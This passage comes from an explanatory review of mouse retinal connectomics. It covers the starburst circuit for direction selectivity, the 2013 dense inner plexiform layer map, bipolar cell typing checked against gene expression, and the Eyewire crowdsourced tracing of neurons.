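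The pattern also accounts for two of Barlow and Levick's observations. They had found that even a short movement inside the receptive field could reveal a ganglion cell's preferred direction. In e2198, starburst synapses covered each ganglion cell's entire dendritic tree, including the half on the preferred side, so selective inhibition was present wherever a small object might move. They had also found that the cell failed to distinguish the two directions at the edge where motion in the preferred direction enters the field. Synapses near that edge tend to come from starburst cells whose bodies lie farther into the field, and a spot confined to the edge may not stimulate those cells enough.

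The map also weakened models in which starburst cells inhibit a ganglion cell with GABA during null motion and excite it with acetylcholine during preferred motion. For the excitation to be directional, many dendrites that point in the preferred direction would have to make synapses on the ganglion cell, and Briggman and colleagues found very few. Their result also limits explanations of how the circuit develops. Different dendrites of one starburst cell connect to different ganglion cells, so synapse formation must depend on something local, such as the dendrite's direction or activity, and not only on the identities of the two cells.

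Briggman and colleagues could not have reached this explanation from the wiring alone. They also needed their own calcium recordings and earlier ones from 2002, which showed that starburst dendrites respond to outward motion. Without the 2002 finding, the map would show a striking regularity with no obvious function. The sample was also small, with six ganglion cells from one mouse.

In *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system*, Sethuramanujam, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) traced dendrites from 82 On starburst cells and 32 On-Off ganglion cells in a different block of mouse retina. They used the known rule in reverse, inferring the ganglion cells' preferred directions from the directions of the starburst dendrites that synapsed on them, and the cells again fell into four groups. This is close to predicting a response from wiring alone, though they did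 not check the predictions with recordings from the same cells.

### The unexplained preference of the starburst dendrite

In the circuit mapped in e2198, a ganglion cell is direction-selective because it receives inhibition from starburst dendrites that are already direction-selective. The 2011 map did not identify what makes those dendrites respond more strongly to outward motion.

One possibility is that the preference arises inside the dendrite. Hausselt, Euler and colleagues argued for this in *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells* (2007), based on the cells' electrical responses to expanding and contracting rings of light. Such a mechanism would depend partly on voltage-sensitive channels in the membrane, which these electron micrographs do not show. Another possibility is that starburst cells inhibit one another. When something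 moves outward along one dendrite, it moves inward along the opposing dendrites of neighbouring cells. Those dendrites then release little GABA, so they inhibit the first one only weakly. A third proposal, from 2014, concerns the timing of signals from the bipolar cells that contact different parts of the dendrite.

In experiments, the need for inhibition onto starburst cells for direction selectivity has varied with the pathway and the stimulus. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, used mice whose starburst cells either could not release GABA or lacked GABA receptors. The Off pathway needed inhibition from other amacrine cells onto Off starburst cells for its best direction selectivity. In the On pathway, ganglion cells needed inhibition onto On starburst cells when an object moved across a noisy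 background, but not when the background was plain.

### Removing the preference

Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) found, in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, that ganglion cells remained selective even when starburst dendrites responded equally to all directions. This suggests that the ganglion cells do not simply inherit their selectivity from those dendrites.

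They had to stop starburst cells from inhibiting one another and, at the same time, remove any contribution from bipolar cells. They used mice that lacked the GABA receptor needed for this inhibition, and blocked the signals from photoreceptors and bipolar cells with drugs. The starburst cells in these mice carried channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets light activate a neuron directly, so a moving spot about a thousand times brighter than usual could still activate them.

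Hanson and colleagues measured starburst output by recording inhibitory currents in ganglion cells. They calculated an index that is 0 when the current is equal for all directions and approaches 1 when it is strongly directional. The index averaged 0.33 in normal mice and 0.28 in mice without the receptor, which was not a statistically significant difference. Inhibition also remained clearly directional when they drove the starburst cells directly in mice with the receptor. When they did the same in mice without the receptor, the index fell to 0.07.

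The seven ganglion cells tested under these conditions should have received strong inhibition whichever way the spot moved. They still fired selectively, with about the same preferred direction and sharpness of tuning as when their photoreceptor input was intact, but their bursts of firing were shorter.

### Selectivity from timing

Hanson and colleagues attribute the remaining selectivity to the timing of excitation and inhibition. A ganglion cell receives acetylcholine from starburst cells on all sides but GABA mainly from those on the null side. An object moving in the preferred direction first activates starburst cells on the preferred side, whose acetylcholine excites the ganglion cell. The ganglion cell has time to fire before the object reaches starburst cells closer to the null side, which inhibit it. An object moving in the null direction first activates the null-side cells, which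 release both transmitters, and the inhibition cancels the excitation, as in Barlow and Levick's veto.

In normal retinas, with a stimulus moving at one millimetre per second, blocking acetylcholine receptors delayed excitation by about 26 milliseconds for every direction of motion. For motion in the preferred direction, this removed most of the lead that excitation normally has over inhibition. Across a range of speeds, that lead corresponded to about 30 micrometres on the retina, as expected if it came from the arrangement of the cells.

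Hanson and colleagues then built a computer model of a ganglion cell in which inhibition was always twice as strong as excitation and only their relative timing depended on direction. The model cell was selective at every speed except the slowest, at which it fired a few times for null motion and its selectivity weakened. Real ganglion cells stay selective during slow movement, so they must have something the model lacked. In a version where the strength of inhibition also depended on direction, timing shaped the first impulses and the strength of inhibition mattered more later.

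The obvious objection is that ganglion cells stayed selective in many earlier experiments that blocked acetylcholine, and most of the experimenters concluded that it only made the responses larger. Hanson and colleagues reply that either mechanism can compensate for the loss of the other, so an experiment that removes one may show almost no effect. This fits their own results, but it also makes it hard to tell how much each mechanism contributes in normal vision. Direct stimulation with light is also artificial, and may not engage channels that normally operate in the starburst dendrite. Hanson and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that the dendrite also has an intrinsic mechanism.

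The experiment does not contradict the 2011 wiring rule, because the timing mechanism also needs GABA to come mainly from the null side, and the uneven distribution of synapses ensures this. It does undermine the interpretation that the wiring matters only because it selects dendrites with the right direction preference. The same connections support at least two ways of detecting direction, and the anatomy doesn't show how much a ganglion cell relies on each.

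### Acetylcholine and the synapses on the map

The timing mechanism depends on acetylcholine arriving from every side, but the map of synapses includes almost no starburst cells on the preferred side. Briggman and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested that acetylcholine might diffuse to dendrites outside the synapse. Sethuramanujam and colleagues later examined 191 starburst varicosities, each with a synapse on one ganglion cell. Nearly a third also touched a second ganglion cell, and 77 per cent had a second ganglion cell within two micrometres. The second cell could have almost any preferred direction. The extra contacts had no visible features of a synapse.

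Sethuramanujam and colleagues recorded from pairs of neighbouring ganglion cells and found that some of the tiny spontaneous currents caused by acetylcholine occurred in both cells at once, while inhibitory currents did not. The number of shared currents best matched the overlap between the two cells if acetylcholine acted within about one micrometre of where it was released. These recordings suggest that the synapse map is a good guide to where GABA acts but misses many of the places where acetylcholine acts, even though the same varicosities release both.

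### When the lopsided inhibition is lost

Mutant mice provide further evidence that the inhibitory connections matter. Before a mouse can see, acetylcholine drives waves of spontaneous activity across its retina. In mice that lack part of an acetylcholine receptor, these waves do not develop normally, and ganglion cells that should prefer horizontal motion lose much of their selectivity, while those that prefer vertical motion keep it. Bistrong, Somaiya and colleagues made paired recordings from starburst cells and horizontal-preferring ganglion cells (*Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner*, 2025). In normal mice, starburst cells on the null side produced more inhibition, as Fried and colleagues had found, but in the mutants this inhibition was much weaker.

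Hanson and colleagues had made GABA release equal for all directions but left the null-side connections in place, and selectivity persisted. Selectivity was impaired in the mutant, where the connections were weaker. The comparison is imperfect because the mutation also reduced excitation. But it did so in vertical-preferring cells too, and those remained selective, so the loss of inhibition is the more likely cause.

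The mutation also affected eye movements. A normal mouse's eyes follow a moving pattern and then jump back, which steadies the image on the retina. The mutants' eyes followed vertical motion normally but did not follow horizontal motion. Bistrong and colleagues attribute the weaker inhibition to fewer GABA synapses forming. However, they measured currents and did not count synapses, so the individual synapses might be weaker instead.

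## 2013: The first dense map of the mouse inner plexiform layer

In 2011 Briggman and colleagues traced starburst cells and direction-selective ganglion cells because physiologists had already linked the two. Two years later Helmstaedter and colleagues, again including Briggman and Denk, traced every neuron whose cell body lay in a patch of mouse retina, then searched the reconstruction for circuits. The patch measured 114 by 80 micrometres, about a tenth of the area Briggman and colleagues had recorded from. Nobody had recorded this retina's responses, so the team could explain function only by comparing the wiring with responses measured in other animals.

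### Joining skeletons to segments

Helmstaedter and colleagues estimated that labelling every voxel in the dataset by hand would cost about 10 million dollars. When they tried to automate the reconstruction entirely, the program broke the cells into many pieces, even when it misclassified only a few per cent of the voxels. Hand-drawn skeletons keep a cell in one piece over long distances but can't be used to measure contacts. Briggman and colleagues had inspected all 9,260 places where two of their skeletons came close, but the new dataset, called e2006, had roughly a million such places.

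The team therefore made skeletons and segments separately and then combined them. More than 224 trained students drew the skeletons. They began with the cell bodies, which they sorted into 496 bipolar, 407 amacrine and 47 ganglion cells by their position and the branches leaving them. On average, six students traced each ganglion cell and four traced each of the others, and software merged their versions. The work took more than 20,000 hours. Because several students traced each cell, the skeletons totalled 2.6 metres but represented only 0.64 metres of branches. Based on earlier tests of the method, the team expected about six errors to remain in each bipolar cell, nine in each ganglion cell and 12 in each amacrine cell.

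A neural network estimated how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels was to belong to the same cell. A program first grouped voxels where this probability was very high, then lowered the threshold in steps so that the groups grew and merged. The resulting segments were still only about as large, on average, as a cube a quarter of a micrometre across. The team assigned each segment to the skeleton that had the most points inside that segment, and a typical cell collected several hundred segments. The students' tracing thus determined which segments made up a cell, whose surface followed the boundaries drawn by the network. The team estimated that about 3 per cent of the volume was assigned to the wrong cell.

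Once the cells' surfaces had been reconstructed, a program could find and measure the contacts between them. The analysis covered 840 neurons and excluded another 110 "orphans", which either had no recognisable shape or resembled no other cell in the patch. The program found 579,724 contacts among the 840 neurons. To test it, the team searched part of one ganglion cell by eye for contacts with a particular amacrine cell and found 16, all of which the program had also found. They also checked 20 contacts picked at random from the program's list and found one false contact, caused by debris.

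### Reading the contact matrix

Helmstaedter and colleagues arranged these measurements in a contact matrix, a table with one row and one column for each cell. Each entry is the total contact area between two cells. Grouping the cells by type produces a smaller table, in which each entry is the share of one type's contact area that is with another type.

The share depends on which cell type's total contact area is the denominator. AII cells, the amacrine cells that carry rod signals, had 23.6 per cent of their contact area with rod bipolar cells, while rod bipolar cells had 38.3 per cent of theirs with AII cells. The shared area is the same, but rod bipolar cells had less contact area overall. AII cells also touched every type of Off cone bipolar cell. These contacts agreed with the night-vision pathway that anatomists had traced by hand, which gave the team some confidence in the rest of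 the table.

Many of the amacrine and ganglion cells had no agreed names, so the team named them by their depth in the inner plexiform layer, which runs from 0 per cent next to the inner nuclear layer to 100 per cent next to the ganglion cell bodies. The ganglion cell type gc31-56, for example, has a quarter of its branch length shallower than 31 per cent and a quarter deeper than 56 per cent. Names of amacrine types start with "ac". The team distinguished 12 types of ganglion cell and 45 of amacrine cell, but they had split groups when in doubt and expected some of these types to turn out to be the same.

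The map is dense only for neurons with cell bodies inside the block. The students did not trace branches that entered from the surrounding tissue. Greene, Kim and Seung (2016) point out in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* that this left gaps in the coverage of ganglion cells. A bipolar cell in e2006 can therefore seem to lack a partner whose cell body lay just outside the block.

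### How much contact makes a synapse

The firmest conclusions come from the zeros in the contact matrix, because cells that never touch share neither a chemical synapse nor a gap junction. Such cells may still communicate, since some transmitters act beyond the synapse, as acetylcholine from starburst cells does. A tracing error that removes a branch could also hide a contact between two cells, but it would have to recur in many cells to hide a connection between two whole types.

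Helmstaedter and colleagues used the area of contact between cells to estimate the probability of a synapse. In a conventionally stained retina, they measured 30 contacts of bipolar cells that were synapses and 63 that were not. The synapses tended to be larger, and from the two distributions the team calculated the probability that a contact of any given area was a synapse. For each pair of cone bipolar and ganglion cells in e2006, they then ran 1,000 simulations using these probabilities to estimate how many of the pair's contacts were synapses. A total contact area of 0.08 square micrometres gave a 50 per cent chance of at least one synapse, and an area of one square micrometre gave a 95 per cent chance.

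For example, the patch contained three ganglion cells of type W3a. A group of 38 bipolar cells touched them at 1,358 places. The simulation gave a median of 483 synapses, or about 13 for each bipolar cell and 161 for each ganglion cell. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 278 and 705, so probably between about a fifth and a half of the contacts were synapses. That range is too wide to estimate the connection's strength well, but it leaves little doubt that the two groups connect.

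The same odds may not apply to amacrine cells, because the calibration used only contacts that involved a bipolar cell. Briggman and colleagues, for instance, had classed about three-quarters of the contacts between starburst and ganglion cells as incidental. The surface stain also usually doesn't show which cell is sending the signal. This hardly matters for ganglion cells, which mainly receive signals within the retina, but when two amacrine cells touch, either or both could be inhibiting the other.

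### Branches that mingle without connecting

Before dense maps existed, anatomists often had only light-microscope images of a few stained cells. When the branches of two cell types mingled, they inferred that the types were connected, an assumption known as Peters' rule. Briggman and colleagues had already found an exception in starburst cells, which cross many ganglion cell dendrites without making synapses on them. In the e2006 dataset, Helmstaedter and colleagues found pairs of cell types whose branches mingled but hardly touched.

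One such pair was a newly discovered bipolar cell type, the XBC, and the ganglion cell type gc47-57. Their branches overlap strongly in depth, but XBCs accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the ganglion cells' contact area. A group of type 5 bipolar cells at the same average depth accounted for 12 per cent. XBCs are rare, but the patch contained only about five times as many cells from the type 5 group, far too few to explain a thirtyfold difference in contact area.

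Another of the team's examples is less clear. On starburst cells had 5.1 per cent of their contact area with type 7 bipolar cells, compared with 1.1 per cent for direction-selective ganglion cells. Most of the starburst dendrites run alongside those of the ganglion cells, so one might expect similar shares. But Greene and colleagues later found that type 7 cells touch On starburst cells mostly near the cell body, where the dendrites have not yet reached their final depth, so depth may explain part of the difference.

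Later maps confirmed that overlap does not reliably predict connections. Greene and colleagues used overlap in depth to predict which bipolar cells would touch On starburst cells. The prediction worked well for three types, but type 6 cells made far less contact than expected. Friedrichsen, Hsiang and colleagues (2024), in *Subcellular pathways through VGluT3-expressing mouse amacrine cells*, found that overlap can also underestimate connections. They identified individual synapses on an amacrine cell called VG3 and simulated bipolar cells connecting to it purely according to overlap. Type 3a cells supplied between 7.5 and 17.1 per cent of the bipolar synapses in almost all the simulations, but 53 per cent in the real tissue.

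Peters' rule therefore cannot establish that two particular cell types connect, or how strongly. A weaker version still holds, because cells must overlap to connect, and nearly every bipolar type that overlapped the VG3 cells made at least a few synapses on them.

### Sorting bipolar cells by their contacts

Bipolar cells are small, so most of those in the patch were nearly complete, and the team could count types and check their mosaics. They found all the types that anatomists had already described in the mouse, and seven cells that matched none of them. Even large genetic screens had missed these cells, the XBCs. Their axons branch in a thin sheet at the same average depth as those of type 5 cells but spread much more widely, while their dendrites are compact and appear to contact cones.

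The team also had reason to doubt that type 5 was a single type. There were too many type 5 cells for the area they covered, and researchers had found two chemically different versions in rats. Axon shape did not clearly separate the mouse cells, so Helmstaedter and colleagues looked for ganglion cells that some type 5 cells touched and others avoided. Two ganglion cell types, gc31-56 and W3a, divided them best. Twenty-two bipolar cells that touched gc31-56 more than W3a formed a regular mosaic with little overlap between their axons, and the team called this group 5A.

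The mosaic is important evidence because the team had chosen the cells almost entirely by their contacts, and selecting cells by random contacts would be unlikely to produce even spacing. The test was not completely independent, though, because the team moved one borderline cell out of the group to avoid an overlap.

The remaining cells, called 5R, overlapped heavily and did not form a mosaic, so the team suspected they were a mixture of types. The team could not classify another ten cells, which did not overlap the dendrites of both ganglion cell types in the patch.

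Greene and colleagues repeated the analysis in a second mouse, using e2198, the larger block from 2011. Volunteers in the online game Eyewire made some of the reconstructions. There were enough ganglion cells to cover the central region completely, so every type 5 cell could touch both partners, and the cells again fell into two clear groups. Greene and colleagues then used small differences in depth to divide type 5 into 5i (inner), 5o (outer) and 5t (thick). Group 5A corresponded almost exactly to 5i. Group 5R was, as suspected, a mixture of 5o and 5t, each of which had its own mosaic.

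### The check from gene expression

Geneticists could test the list of types without using anatomy. In *Comprehensive Classification of Retinal Bipolar Neurons by Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Shekhar, Lapan and colleagues (2016) measured which genes were active in each of about 25,000 mouse bipolar cells. An algorithm sorted the cells into clusters by gene activity alone, without information about known types. The team then labelled cells from each cluster to see their shapes, and compared several of those shapes with the reconstructions from e2006.

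They found 15 types, including every type anatomists had reported. Type 5 and its relatives formed four clusters. Cells in one, BC5D, had the wide, thin axons of the XBC, and cells in another, BC5A, had the thick dendritic stalks of the 5A cells in e2006. The other two clusters presumably make up the mixed 5R group. One of these, BC5C, has axons that branch at two depths, so it plausibly matches 5t, whose branches are also weakly concentrated at two depths.

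| Contacts and shape in e2006 | Depth, in Greene and colleagues | Gene activity, in Shekhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | 5i | BC5A |
| 5R | 5o and 5t | BC5B and BC5C (by elimination) |
| XBC | XBC | BC5D |
| Not identified as a bipolar type | Not identified | BC1B |

The agreement on type 5 is good evidence that contacts can reveal real types. The map failed on BC1B, a type of bipolar cell that in adults lacks the usual dendrite reaching up to the photoreceptors. Its cell body sits among the amacrine cells, and it looks like one of them. Shekhar and colleagues found that it starts with the usual bipolar shape, then loses its dendrite and moves. In one line of mice, the share of these cells without a dendrite rose from 3 per cent six days after birth to more than 80 per cent by day 17. The e2006 mouse was 30 days old, so most of its BC1B cells had probably already lost their dendrites.

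The e2006 reconstruction probably included BC1B cells but classified them as amacrine cells. The students traced every neuron with a cell body in the patch, but they had first sorted the cell bodies by position and visible branches, and by those criteria a BC1B cell looks like an amacrine cell. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have made this mistake, though they did not look for the cells in e2006. A different stain might have prevented it, because the surface stain used in e2006 hides the ribbons in the cell's axon. According to *Classification of Mouse Retinal Bipolar Cells*, Della Santina and colleagues discovered the same cell in 2016 by injecting dye, and then mapped its ribbons with electron microscopy.

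The case also shows how hard it is to know when a list of types is complete. In February 2016, six months before the genetic results, Greene and colleagues judged the catalogue of mouse bipolar types "likely complete". They assumed that the cells of every type cover the retina with little overlap, and that no type is so large and sparse that it could be absent from both e2006 and e2198. These assumptions don't help find a missing type if its cells were put in the wrong class before anyone checked their mosaic.

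The genetic list of bipolar cell types has held up better. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* (2024) combined data from 147,700 bipolar cells and again found only 15 types, and the Eyewire II team found all 15 in a new electron-microscope volume in 2026. BC1B is probably not unique to mice. *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* (2023) reports a cluster of cells with matching gene expression in 10 of 13 mammals, as well as in chicks and lizards, although anatomists had so far identified the cell only in mice.

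### Why W3 cells prefer dark spots

Helmstaedter and colleagues used the map to explain a response that physiologists already knew about in the W3 cell, the most numerous type of ganglion cell in the mouse. W3 fires when a small object moves and stays almost silent when the whole scene moves. It also responds much more strongly when a small spot darkens than when one brightens.

The map contained two candidates for this cell, W3a and W3b. W3b touched On bipolar cells about twice as much as Off bipolar cells, which does not fit a cell that responds more strongly to dark spots. W3a divided its contact evenly between the two, with 10.9 per cent each, so the team thought it the better match. Because an even division would not by itself explain a stronger response to darkening, they proposed that an amacrine type, ac44-54, accounts for it. This type touches W3a cells extensively, and most of its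 bipolar contact is with On cells.

If ac44-54 is inhibitory, it could explain why the W3 cell responds more weakly when a spot brightens than when it darkens. When a spot brightens, On bipolar cells excite both the W3 cell and ac44-54, which inhibits the W3 cell. When a spot darkens, Off bipolar cells excite the W3 cell, and the team found no matching amacrine pathway to oppose them.

They also suggested that ac43-49, which touches W3a cells and receives contacts from both On and Off bipolar cells, might help silence the W3 cell when something moves just outside the centre of its receptive field. They thought it was unlikely to be the main source of suppression from farther away, which earlier work had attributed to an amacrine cell with several long, axon-like branches.

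Both proposals assume that contacts are synapses, that the amacrine cell sends the signal and that it inhibits its target. These assumptions are reasonable for a typical amacrine cell, but the team could not confirm any of them from e2006. The team also assumed that the W3 cell's excitation comes from bipolar cells, as it does in most ganglion cells, but much of it comes from an amacrine cell.

### An amacrine cell that excites

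In *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion and provides feature-selective input*, Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015) recorded from VG3 cells, which are named after VGluT3, a protein that loads glutamate into vesicles. This protein lets VG3 cells excite their targets, as bipolar cells do. A patterned patch moving by itself in the centre of the receptive field excited the VG3 cells, but the same motion across both the centre and the surround inhibited them. VG3 cells therefore distinguish a moving object from a moving scene before any signal reaches a W3 cell.

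To see whether the two types connect, Kim and colleagues labelled a protein that gathers at excitatory synapses on W3 dendrites. More than half of the labelled spots lay next to a swelling on a VG3 cell. When they shuffled the positions of the spots by computer, few did. They then recorded from W3 cells in mice without VGluT3, which only VG3 cells use in the retina. Excitatory current during motion in the centre fell by about half, and the W3 cells fired less. Excitation during motion of the whole scene did not change. The layers of the retina and the W3 cells' dendrites looked normal in these mice, so abnormal development is an unlikely explanation for the weaker responses.

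This result affects the 2013 account of dark spots because some of the W3 cell's preference for darkening could come from its excitatory input, whether or not ac44-54 suppresses the response to brightening. VG3 cells respond more strongly to darkening than to brightening, and Friedrichsen and colleagues found that about 65 per cent of the bipolar synapses onto VG3 cells come from Off cells. Kim and colleagues did not compare small dark and bright spots in W3 cells, so their experiments do not show how much each mechanism contributes. Silencing ac44-54 would be a more direct test, since the W3 cell's response to brightening should grow if ac44-54 normally suppresses it.

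The proposal about ac43-49 also remains open. Kim and colleagues found that tetrodotoxin, which blocks impulses, stopped motion in the surround from suppressing VG3 cells. Earlier work had found that suppression of the W3 cell's excitatory input depends on amacrine cells that fire impulses, but Kim and colleagues did not identify those cells. The anatomy of ac43-49 doesn't show whether it fires impulses. Even if it doesn't, it could still inhibit W3 cells directly from nearby.

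### Could the map have shown it?

VG3 cells were almost certainly in e2006. Kim and colleagues counted about 900 of them per square millimetre, so e2006 should contain at least eight, presumably listed under one of the depth-based amacrine names. A careful reader of the matrix could have found an amacrine type that touches both On and Off bipolar cells and also touches W3 cells. But the reader would have had no evidence from the matrix that this type excites W3 cells, and would naturally have assumed that it inhibits them, as Helmstaedter and colleagues assumed for ac43-49 and ac44-54.

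A stain that revealed synapses would have confirmed the connection but not shown whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Friedrichsen and colleagues marked individual synapses in their map and found that W3 cells received about a fifth of the VG3 cells' synapses on ganglion cells, more than any other type. They identified the VG3 cells by a genetic label and knew from earlier recordings that these cells release glutamate.

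Even knowing which transmitters a VG3 cell contains would not show whether a given synapse excites or inhibits its target, because VG3 cells release both glutamate and the inhibitory transmitter glycine. They excite W3 cells but inhibit "suppressed-by-contrast" ganglion cells, which fire less when something changes in their receptive field. *A circuit suppressing retinal drive to the optokinetic system* (2023) reports that VG3 cells also inhibit the On direction-selective ganglion cells that help stabilise the eyes. To infer a VG3 synapse's effect from anatomy, a researcher would need to know which transmitter it releases and which receptors the target has there.

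The number of synapses can also be a poor measure of a connection's strength. Recordings had led Friedrichsen and colleagues to expect strong connections from VG3 cells to suppressed-by-contrast cells, but they identified only one likely cell of the relevant type. It received five synapses from VG3 cells, about 1 per cent of the VG3 output to ganglion cells. One of the five was exceptionally large, and they suggest that its size may make up for the small number. Their sample was small, so they may also have missed other such connections.

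### The XBC and gc31-56

Helmstaedter and colleagues could describe the XBC's connections in some detail but not its purpose. Compared with most bipolar types, the XBC has less of its contact area with ganglion cells and more with amacrine cells. One of these amacrine cells, ac38-56, touches XBCs in the On layer and an Off ganglion cell, gc35-41, in the Off layer. If ac38-56 is inhibitory and carries signals from XBCs to gc35-41, brightening would excite the XBC and suppress the Off ganglion cell. Because XBCs are sparse, they probably do not carry fine spatial detail, and the team speculated that they help the retina adjust to the overall level of light.

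Later work has added clues but has not established a role for the XBC. On bipolar cells detect light through a glutamate receptor, and Shekhar and colleagues found that BC5D, the genetic match for the XBC, makes much less messenger RNA for that receptor than other On types do. The XBC's responses may therefore be weaker or otherwise unusual, but gene activity is only indirect evidence of that. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that XBCs supply about 3 per cent of the bipolar synapses on VG3 cells, so they have at least a small connection to the circuit for object motion. Neither result tests the idea about light level.

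In their abstract, Helmstaedter and colleagues make their boldest functional claim from the map, predicting that gc31-56, the ganglion cell type that had helped to divide the type 5 bipolar cells, is sensitive to motion. Its branches fill the space between the two layers of starburst dendrites, and it touches both On and Off starburst cells. Starburst cells accounted for 12.5 per cent of its contact area, compared with 20.6 per cent for the On-Off direction-selective ganglion cell. Helmstaedter and colleagues are more cautious in the discussion, where they write that it would be interesting to find out whether the cell is sensitive to direction "or at least motion sensitive".

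The prediction is hard to disprove because many ganglion cells respond to motion in some way, and the team did not specify a stimulus, a preferred direction or the strength of the response. The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks from the percentages, because an unknown share of the starburst contacts may be incidental. Starburst contact alone does not imply direction selectivity, which in the known circuit depends on inhibition that comes mainly from one side. If gc31-56 received synapses equally from starburst dendrites pointing in every direction, it could respond to motion without preferring any direction.

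The cell had 10.7 per cent of its contact area with type 5 On bipolar cells and only about 5 per cent with all the Off bipolar types combined, even though its branches are almost symmetrical between the On and Off layers. Helmstaedter and colleagues could not explain the imbalance. From the branches alone, an anatomist would expect similar responses to brightening and darkening, but the contacts suggest a second, more specific prediction, that brightening should excite the cell more strongly. Unequal synapses or amacrine input could cancel the difference.

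In 2016 Greene and colleagues found 16 more gc31-56 cells in e2198, so the type was not an accident of one small patch. They used these cells to sort bipolar cells but did not report their light responses, so their study left the prediction untested. However, e2198 could make the prediction more specific, because Greene and colleagues had reconstructed 156 starburst cells there, many far more complete than any in e2006. A researcher could measure which way the starburst dendrites point where their varicosities touch each gc31-56 cell, as Briggman and colleagues had done for the known direction-selective cells. A strong bias toward one direction would predict a preferred direction for each cell, and a single set of recordings could then prove the prediction wrong.

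## 2014: Eyewire and a proposed wiring for motion detection

The 2011 map did not explain why a starburst dendrite responds more strongly to outward motion than to inward motion. Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, looked for the answer in the bipolar cells that excite the dendrite. They suspected that slow bipolar cells contact it near the cell body and faster ones contact it farther out, an arrangement they called space-time wiring specificity. An object moving outward would then trigger the slow signal first and the fast signal later, so both would arrive together. They needed whole starburst dendrites to test this. These are about 150 micrometres long and would not fit inside the e2006 patch, so they used e2198, the larger block from the 2011 study.

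### Tracing neurons as a game

Briggman and colleagues had traced only 30 cells in e2198, and the new study needed several hundred. Sebastian Seung's laboratory, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited volunteers through Eyewire, an online game it launched in December 2012. By early 2014, more than 100,000 people from over 130 countries had registered, most with no training in neuroscience.

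As in the 2013 map, a neural network and a second program divided the block into small fragments of neurons, here called supervoxels. The players then decided which fragments belonged to the same neuron.

Each player received an image cube 256 voxels on a side, or about 4 by 4 by 6 micrometres of retina at the voxel size Eyewire gives for e2198. One piece of a neuron, the seed, was already coloured. The player moved through the grey slices and clicked wherever the branch seemed to continue, and each click coloured a whole supervoxel. When the branch seemed complete, the player submitted the cube and received a score.

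Nobody knew the right answer in advance, so the game scored players on how well they agreed. Typically five to ten people coloured the same cube independently, and each scored well for choosing the same supervoxels as the others. Matt Balkam, one of the game's developers, explains in *How Do We Get From One Cube To A Complete Neuron?* that agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, because people who clicked at random would rarely pick the same pieces. Where the agreed branch left the cube, a program created a new cube next door and used the end of the branch as its seed. Reconstructing a neuron took a few thousand cubes. The reconstruction grew more slowly as the branches ran out, and laboratory staff then decided when to stop, knowing that they might miss some small branches.

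### When most players make the same mistake

Voting corrects scattered errors, because other players will probably notice a branch that one player misses. It works less well when most players make the same mistake, as happened with starburst cells. Their dendrites are so thin that they can seem to end in the middle of a cube, and dark patches inside their varicosities can look like cell boundaries. Beginners tended to stop too early, while experienced players kept searching because they knew that most cubes contain no branch endings.

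According to Eyewire's *Weighted Votes*, the game could not map starburst cells at first because the average player lost track of the branch before reaching the far side of the cube. In March 2013 the laboratory introduced a qualifying test made of starburst cubes. It also began weighting votes, giving a tenth of a vote to players whose accuracy on starburst cells was below 80 per cent. Laboratory experts could overrule the players through an account named GrimReaper, whose corrections count as a million votes under the rules in Eyewire's *The Consensus*. They used it to cut off false branches and extend those that had stopped too soon.

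Kim and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of the coloured material that belongs to the neuron, and recall, the share of the neuron that the player coloured. On one ganglion cell, the combined vote was much more accurate than any of the 5,881 individual players. Players improved over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours of practice. Once the qualified players had taken on most of the starburst tracing, the experts needed to correct 8 per cent of the players' cubes.

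The team compared the finished reconstructions with the versions that existed just before the last corrections. Precision was 0.99 for starburst cells and 0.96 for bipolar cells. Recall was probably somewhat lower, since an extra branch is easier to notice than a missing one. These figures show how little the experts changed at the end, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with an independent tracing. The players' own accuracy scores have a similar weakness. They are measured against the players' consensus with any expert corrections added, and Eyewire's *F-Scores and Accuracy* acknowledges that a consensus may occasionally include a wrong piece.

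Volunteers traced less of the final map than the game's publicity might suggest. Of the 79 Off starburst cells in the study, players reconstructed 20 on their own, the laboratory's paid tracers reconstructed 50, and the two groups shared nine. The paid tracers also reconstructed all 195 Off bipolar axons, because neither volunteers nor experts could follow such irregular shapes inside the game's small cubes. The 100 most active volunteers completed about half of all the cubes. Kim and colleagues concluded that the crowd had not replaced experts, but that some volunteers had become experts themselves. For the successor project, Eyewire II, Ströh and colleagues rely on a consortium of more than 30 laboratories.

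### Near and far inputs

The team sorted the Off bipolar cells into five types by the depth and size of their axons, and checked this classification against the cells' mosaics. They then measured the contact area between every bipolar cell and every starburst cell, and grouped the pairs by bipolar type and by the distance between the bipolar axon and the starburst cell body. Starburst dendrites branch and then taper, so they have far more surface at some distances than at others. The team therefore expressed contact as a percentage of the starburst surface available at each distance.

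Bipolar cells of types 2 and 3a touched the starburst cells more than the other three types did. Type 2 cells mostly touched dendrites near the cell body, and type 3a cells mostly farther out. Bipolar cells of all types made little contact near the dendrites' tips. This was unexpected because anatomists had believed that synapses from other cells cover the whole length of a starburst dendrite.

The timing came from recordings that two other groups published in 2013. In *Spikes in mammalian bipolar cells support temporal layering of the inner retina*, Baden and colleagues measured calcium inside the axon terminals of bipolar cells. The other group imaged the glutamate around the terminals. Together the recordings indicate that type 2 cells respond 50 to 100 milliseconds later than type 3a cells. Type 2 responses are also more sustained, meaning that they last longer after a change in light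 than the more transient type 3a responses.

### A worked example

Suppose two inputs lie 50 micrometres apart on a dendrite and the near one responds 100 milliseconds late. A bar moving at 0.5 millimetres per second takes the same 100 milliseconds to travel between them.

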